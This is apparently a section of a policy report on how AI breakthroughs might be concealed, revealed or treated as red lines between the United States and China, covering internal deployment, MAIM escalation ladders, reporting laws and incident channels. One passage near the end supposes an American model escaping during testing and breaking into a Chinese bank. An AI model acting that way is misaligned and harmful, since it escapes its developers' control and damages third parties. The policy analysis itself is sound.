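Outside experts have a good record of catching exaggerated claims about AI and crime. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Two days later ESET learned that it had found a university research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 80%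 of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of its four authors worked for a security company. MIT's business school withdrew the paper after security researchers ridiculed its evidence, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. Experts could examine the malware or the paper's methods in these cases, but they could not check a secret report about a laboratory in Shanghai the same way.

Even a prompt correction may not prevent an attack. On 24 February 2026 President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Two days later, Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) reported in *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* that American intelligence thought Iran might need until 2035 to build a usable one. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The missiles were only one of Trump's stated reasons, so correcting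 that claim left the others in place. A president who wanted to attack an AI programme could also give several reasons.

Past deceptions make people harder to persuade, and officials know it. The NSA delayed releasing Hanyok's study partly because senior staff feared comparisons with Iraq, according to the National Security Archive. In August 2013 the British parliament voted against joining air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. Many members cited the false claims about Iraq, although the chemical weapons in Syria were real.

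## How could a trigger be hidden or played down?

Someone who wants to avoid alarming a rival must hide a potential trigger or make it seem unimportant. An AI developer can keep a powerful model inside the company, release a large advance in small steps, or describe a serious event as routine. Developers already do the first two, mostly for reasons unrelated to foreign governments.

### Models that stay inside the company

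Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company before, or without, releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the most advanced systems to be used this way first, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some may never reach the public. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models good enough to do AI research to themselves, and four expected a public release. A company could also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the full one.

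Nobody outside the AI companies knows how far their unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to a Chinese account of the article, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), these sources said that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to release future models at all. The account doesn't include an estimate of the lead in months. As a rough guide, OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimated, a six-month delay there would hide as much progress as a year's delay did before.

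Companies do reveal some of what their unreleased models can do. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic work out an approach to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs. Rivals can check the proofs but can't test the models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that this makes it hard to judge what a thief could do with the models. A company's lead can also grow without outsiders seeing it, because the company can use its best model internally to build the next one.

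### Small steps and routine descriptions

According to *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), Anthropic released a model every 116 days on average in 2024 and every 29 days in the first half of 2026. Even if its progress had doubled in speed over that time, each release would have been half as big a step as before. Such steps are poor focal points because none stands out from the one before it.

Frequent small releases are weak evidence of concealment. Some are smaller, cheaper models, and companies compete for customers by updating often. OpenAI has long defended gradual release as a way to give society time to adapt. An analyst can also still see most of the overall change by comparing this year's best model with last year's.

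Releasing a model to some people before others can make the public safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that gives a new system to cyber defenders first and leaves attackers one generation behind, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. But a foreign government that also has to wait has only the developer's word that the delay is for safety.

There is less evidence that AI companies pass off serious events as routine, partly because nobody would hear of a successful case. The closest example is the theft of technical details from OpenAI's messaging system in 2023. Executives reportedly decided, perhaps correctly, that it was no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government.

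A company could also describe sabotage as a breakdown. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or almost eight a day, and most came from faulty hardware or software. One more interruption, caused by sabotage, would attract little attention. The company might sincerely believe it was an accident, in which case only the saboteur would know it was deliberate.

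### When does a state show what it has?

Governments face a similar choice about whether to reveal secret weapons. A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it. But a rival that learns of a weapon can look for a defence against it.

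States have most reason to hide a weapon that is powerful but easy to counter. Suppose that a state would lose 100 units in a war and that the chance of war is 10%. A secret weapon would cut the loss in a war to 80, so the expected loss is 8. If the state reveals the weapon, its rival adapts and the loss in a war rises to 90. Revealing it is still worthwhile if that lowers the chance of war below about 8.9%. Now suppose that the secret weapon would cut the loss in a war to 20, but that the loss would still rise to 90 if the rival knew about it. The expected loss with secrecy is only 2, so revealing the weapon would have to lower the chance of war below about 2.2% to be worthwhile.

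Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, identify two conditions that make a state more willing to reveal a secret capability in peacetime. The first is that the state could duplicate the capability, so it would not lose everything if a rival found a defence. The second is doubt about whether the rival could find one. The paper's main case is the American ability to hunt Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War.

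By this reasoning, a government should reveal that its AI can find software flaws but hide the flaws it has found. A rival can repair a known flaw in days but can't easily stop a model from finding new ones. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends showing what weapons in general can do while keeping their technical details secret. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly in war, because its users can't practise with it under realistic conditions.

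A demonstration can also help a rival copy the technology. Allison, Herzog and colleagues debated this danger with Green and Long in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). When OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning, but everyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months later.

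Revealing an unfinished AI project invites sabotage, so a state that expects a decisive lead has reason to stay silent until it has one. It might then announce the result to deter an attack. Its rival, having heard nothing for a long time, would learn of the whole advance in one day.

### Why would a rival help to keep the secret?

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence detected them and concluded by early 1952 that a "de facto air war" was under way between the Soviet Union and the United Nations forces. The US government kept the secret, even though the pilots were killing Americans.

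The political scientist Austin Carson studied such cases in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019) explains Carson's view that rivals sometimes collude, usually without any agreement, to keep a conflict from growing. Secrecy protects leaders from hawks at home who would demand a stronger response. By acting secretly when it could have acted openly, the attacker also shows the other side that it wants to limit the fight. Leaders can therefore ignore what both governments know, as long as neither acknowledges it.

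The American U-2 spy plane shows how much acknowledgement can matter. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, and Soviet radar tracked it from the start. At first, Moscow objected publicly. Its ambassador delivered a protest on 10 July and told reporters which cities the aircraft had crossed, according to Press' *Soviet Protest Rejected* (1956). The USSR then raised the matter with the president of the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956*. An American air force spokesman replied that no air force planes had flown over Soviet territory. This was a narrow denial, because the CIA ran the flights.

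After that, Moscow had little to gain from publicity. The U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* explains that without proof, a complaint would mainly have drawn attention to the Soviet inability to shoot the planes down. Soviet forces kept trying, but Alexander Orlov, a Soviet air-defence officer, recalls in *The U-2 Program* that a U-2 spent more than six hours over Soviet territory on 9 April 1960, and that Khrushchev was furious.

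Khrushchev tolerated American U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union for almost four years, while nobody expected him to respond to them. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived. American officials said that he had been on a routine weather flight and had blacked out. Khrushchev then revealed that Powers was alive and that the Soviets had recovered his camera. He was still willing to go ahead with a summit in Paris if President Eisenhower denied knowing about the flights and the United States apologised. Instead, on 11 May, Eisenhower defended the flights and admitted that he had known everything about them. If Khrushchev had then done nothing, he would have seemed to accept an American right to spy, so he walked out of the summit.

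### The reactor that neither side wanted to discuss

In March 2007 Israeli agents copied about three dozen photographs from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. The photographs showed the inside of an almost finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Israel wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, but feared a war. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) describes how Israeli officials planned to leave Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a "zone of denial". If Israel claimed no credit, Assad could avoid admitting that he had secretly built a reactor and failed to defend it, and he would be under less pressure to retaliate.

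Israeli aircraft bombed a Syrian reactor just after midnight on 6 September 2007. PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* reports that the pre-mission briefing included an order not to attribute the attack to Israel. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped ammunition in deserted areas. Three weeks later, Assad said the planes had hit an unused military building. Israel asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing, and Washington withheld its intelligence for seven months to avoid provoking Syria to respond, according to The Washington Times (2008). Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

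Syria never retaliated, but this doesn't prove that the silence was the reason. Assad had also avoided fighting Israel during its war in Lebanon the year before, and he may never have wanted a war. The case is still the closest precedent for quiet sabotage of an AI project, because it was a preventive attack and neither side told the public the whole truth. If American saboteurs ruined a Chinese training run, Beijing could likewise hide the attack by calling it a technical failure, and so avoid demands for revenge.

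Carson's explanation fitted 12 of the 16 interventions he examined. But John Schuessler, in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), suggests that states fight in secret partly because they can accept losing these conflicts. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI would not think it could accept losing. Silence would spare the government from having to respond in public and would make a coalition harder to assemble. But its leaders could still act on what they had learned, including by ordering sabotage.

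### Is secrecy safer than publicity?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps warns about the uncertain years before AGI and argues against secrecy. AI has few visible signs that rivals can count, as they can count missiles, so states tend to assume the worst about one another. She proposes that they follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and information about models. She recognises that a state that opens up alone may lose an advantage to one that doesn't.

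Kreps's argument can be reconciled with Carson's. In Carson's cases, both governments knew what was happening and kept it from the public, while Kreps is worried about what the rival government doesn't know. A crisis is probably easiest to control when the rival is well informed but nobody has forced it to respond, and a rival isn't well informed about a model hidden inside a company.

When a government discovers a hidden project late, years of gradual work can become a sudden crisis with little time to act, as happened with Syria's nuclear reactor. The project began in the early 2000s, but by the time Israel saw photographs of the reactor, it was close to starting up. INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* calls the discovery a "strategic surprise". Prime Minister Ehud Olmert promised to destroy the reactor as soon as possible, and Israel did so six months later.

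The same could happen with AI. In the earlier calculation, a government puts the chance that its rival gains a decisive lead, p, at 0.10 and acts if p rises above one third. Suppose the rival makes eight advances, each of which raises the odds by 30%. If the government sees them one at a time, p passes one third at the sixth, and the government has had five earlier chances to ask questions, catch up or protect itself. If the rival hides them all and a leak reveals them together, p jumps from 0.10 to about 0.48. The concealment is also evidence, and if a rival heading for a decisive lead is twice as likely to hide its progress as one that isn't, p rises to 0.64.

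A developer may still prefer secrecy, because its rival might not find out until it is too late to act. The developer would then avoid an attack on its project, but only by winning the race, which is the outcome its rival feared.

### Leaks, resignations and reporting laws

Secrets of this kind are becoming harder to keep. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators among the reasons that outsiders now expose covert operations more often. Employees of AI companies also talk, as the article by Mills shows, and some resign with a public warning, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. But a leak rarely gives a foreign government enough information to judge a model, and the company can refuse to confirm the leak. Companies also choose when to release data that they publish voluntarily, and OpenAI's loss figures came out nine months after the change they revealed.

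Two American states require developers to report some incidents whether they want to or not.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
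| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report by the office |

California exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law, though officials may share them with the federal government. Large developers must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The US government could therefore learn of an incident that the Chinese government would hear about only through spying or a leak.

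The laws also leave out some of the events most likely to alarm a rival. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and a breakthrough does not count. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules do not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", so a company might run a powerful model internally for months and call it research.

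California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect them if they talk to journalists. An employee who uses only the protected channels can therefore warn the American authorities about a hidden model without the public or a rival government hearing of it.

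## Would agreeing on triggers in advance make conflict less likely?

The American and Chinese governments could make a sudden discovery less dangerous by telling each other beforehand which AI developments they would not tolerate. MAIM's proponents recommend this because they think that a state will be tempted to sabotage a threatening AI project whatever anyone advises, and that its rival can avoid provoking an attack only if it knows what would provoke one.

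In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. According to *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, their appendix also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities. The cyberattack threshold may already be out of date, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "critical" cybersecurity rating in September 2026 and no foreign government is known to have attacked the company in response.

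Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make clear how they would respond. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often, and open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks follow, then hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To limit the damage, states would build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary customer services. The inspectors could be AI systems that examine code on site and report only whether the facility is building a destabilising model.

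### Can a red line catch gradual progress?

A red line works only if a rival can't do the dangerous thing without crossing it, and if others can see it being crossed. The MIRI essay argues that a ban on fully automated research probably meets neither condition. Once AI systems are doing all the research, other states may have very little time to respond. Before that, a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October 2026, with no month that was an obvious time for Beijing to object.

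Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if automated research proves too late a threshold, inspections would let states commit to earlier ones. But the MIRI essay points out that progress in AI is general. A model that programs better will probably be better at AI research too, but its developer can't predict by how much, and software added after training can extend its abilities further. An early red line based on capability would therefore cover many commercial products that MAIM's proponents want to allow. The essay argues that a line based on computing power or chip-making would be better.

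| Proposed red line | Could a rival see it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do all of a developer's research | Only through spies, leaks or inspections | It may come too late, after many small steps |
| A model reaches expert level in virology or sophisticated hacking | Often, if the developer releases or describes the model | Some models may already have crossed it |
| A developer gathers more than a set amount of computing power | Usually, from satellite images and chip sales | Ordinary AI services need large data centres too |
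| A country makes advanced AI chips | Usually, because few factories can make them | A limit would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through inspections. A state could instead threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but the essay warns that other states would resist this as blackmail.

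Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with espionage, vague red lines and mild sabotage. If the rival then refuses to talk and fortifies its data centres, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as ample confirmation of hostile intent. That inference seems too strong, because a company that fears thieves would also fortify its data centres, and the RAND researchers who criticise MAIM recommend doing so to keep the peace. If the United States followed the RAND advice and China followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, China could mistake fortification meant to remove the temptation to attack for preparation for a bid for dominance.

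### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state also has to believe that sabotage would work and that its rival would dare to try it. According to the MIRI essay, sabotage probably couldn't do more than delay a project, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay's author has also seen players in AI wargames sabotage each other's projects repeatedly, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Mazarr and his colleagues add that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

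Suppose a state would gain 100 units by winning the race and lose 20 if sabotage ruined its project. If sabotage works 30% of the time, racing is worth an average of 64 units (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20). Sabotage would have to work more than 83% of the time to make racing worse than doing nothing. But if the state could get 50 units from a deal to share the benefits of slower progress, racing would be the worse choice if sabotage worked more than about 42% of the time. The MIRI essay therefore recommends research on combining threats with inducements.

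Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose less alarming methods if rivals threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous ones.

America has vaguely threatened nuclear retaliation for a severe cyberattack, and both sides of this debate cite that threat as evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja infer from it that red lines needn't be precise, while Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. The threat probably wouldn't cover covert sabotage of a training run, but it could well deter more destructive attacks.

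### How a public red line could cause a mistake

Mazarr and his colleagues fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance", with each side ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Announcing a red line could make this worse, because a government that fails to enforce it looks weak.

In the earlier calculation, sabotage cost 10 units and brought a benefit of 30 if the alarm was true, so the government should act only if the probability of a true alarm was above one third. If ignoring an apparent violation of a public red line would cost it 5 units in lost credibility, it should act at any probability above one sixth. About 30% of the 135 alarms in the earlier example were true, so the government would now act on all of them, and 95 of its attacks would be mistakes.

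A red line could also have the opposite effect, if it deters the rival and the government knows this. Suppose the rival would now automate its research in only 10 of 1,000 situations instead of 50. With the same error rates, there would be 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm would be only about 7% likely to be true, and the government should ignore it despite the loss of credibility. So the danger is greatest when a government has staked its reputation on a red line but doubts that its rival will respect it.

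The escalation ladder is supposed to make mistakes less harmful, because states would try mild sabotage first. But Hendrycks and colleagues make conflicting recommendations about the mildest attacks. They say everyone must understand a state's readiness to sabotage, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also recommend attacks that leave few signs, since training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. If a developer blames the effects on faulty chips, it has not received a warning. The attacker could explain privately what it had done, but it would then lose the benefit of secrecy.

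### What would the alternatives do on the day after?

Suppose Chinese intelligence discovers that an American company had automated its research a month earlier. Under MAIM, China would warn the United States, demand access to the company's data centres and begin sabotage if the United States refused. Three other proposals are meant to make such a discovery less dangerous.

Under Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the whole country for AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to strike first.

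If both governments had adopted this plan, Beijing would spend the day after its discovery finding out which American abilities were improving fastest. It would have its own AI research to fall back on, and its data centres and weapons would be hard to disable. The promise not to attack would probably matter least. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work, and a state could break this one secretly.

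Frelinger and Mueller, whose AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, want the United States to develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. If the roles were reversed and a Chinese company had automated its research, Washington would ask what China's armed forces could soon do with the results and prepare a defence, rather than try to stop the research. A false alarm would then do much less harm, because better defences are useful even if the report is wrong. But the strategy depends on defences keeping up, and they might not if a breakthrough led to new weapons within weeks.

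Neither plan would reassure a government that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful anyway. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince such a government that it would not use its power to threaten that country's survival. Spending money to show good intentions would not work, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack, so it would spend just as much. A public promise is better, but a country that AI had made dominant might no longer care about its reputation, and its leaders could change their minds or be replaced.

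Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. In principle, a model that reliably refused to help attack another country's sovereignty would remove the danger. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and Beijing would have to check that the United States had no secret model without this restriction.

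Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any assurance would satisfy a rival such as Russia. Patell and Guest accept that complete reassurance is probably out of reach, but a rival that isn't sure it faces disaster may not need it. Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance of a decisive American lead, and expects to lose 100 units if Washington abuses that lead and 20 if it doesn't. If Beijing is certain of abuse, sabotage with a 30% chance of success has an expected benefit of 12 units, which is more than the 10 units Beijing would lose by attempting it. If American assurances lower the chance of abuse to 75%, the expected loss from an American lead falls to 80 units and the benefit of sabotage to 9.6. Beijing should then hold back, even though it still thinks abuse is likely.

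Washington couldn't arrange most of this the day after an alarming event. An escrow agreement takes time to negotiate, dispersed data centres take years to build, and a promise made under threat of attack is hard to believe.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

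A red line against superintelligence will be difficult to write if one government uses that word for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements from both governments. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", because Trump prefers that name for AI. It said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places.

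The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but didn't define it. Washington had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

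The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the agreement would not limit AI development in any case. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a competitive tool to take aggressive action together (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

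An incident channel could still be useful without agreement on red lines. If an American model escaped during testing and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A comparable AI agreement could require notice of escaped models and unexplained intrusions into important networks.

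The channel's speed would depend on how quickly people used it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments also can't report an incident until they know about it, and a developer may take days to disclose one, as OpenAI reportedly did after the Hugging Face break-in. By then, Beijing might already have decided who was to blame.

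### Would a ban on self-improving AI create a trigger?

An international ban could set a red line and threaten a response to any violation. According to the MIRI essay, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Under such a moratorium, a violation would be an explicit trigger, although governments would still have to agree that it had happened.

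In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar later called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason. Such a law would let American authorities act against companies in the United States, but it would not in itself threaten China.

A US law on AI self-improvement could create triggers by accident. Congress would have to define self-improvement, and China could adopt that definition as its own red line. If American prosecutors then charged a company with breaking the law, China would have official evidence of who had crossed the line and when. Exempting a military project might alarm China even more, since it would suggest that the US government wanted the dangerous technology for itself.

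A ban that stopped only American companies would also give Washington a new fear of falling behind Chinese companies. A matching Chinese law would remove that fear only if each government could check that the other was enforcing its own law.
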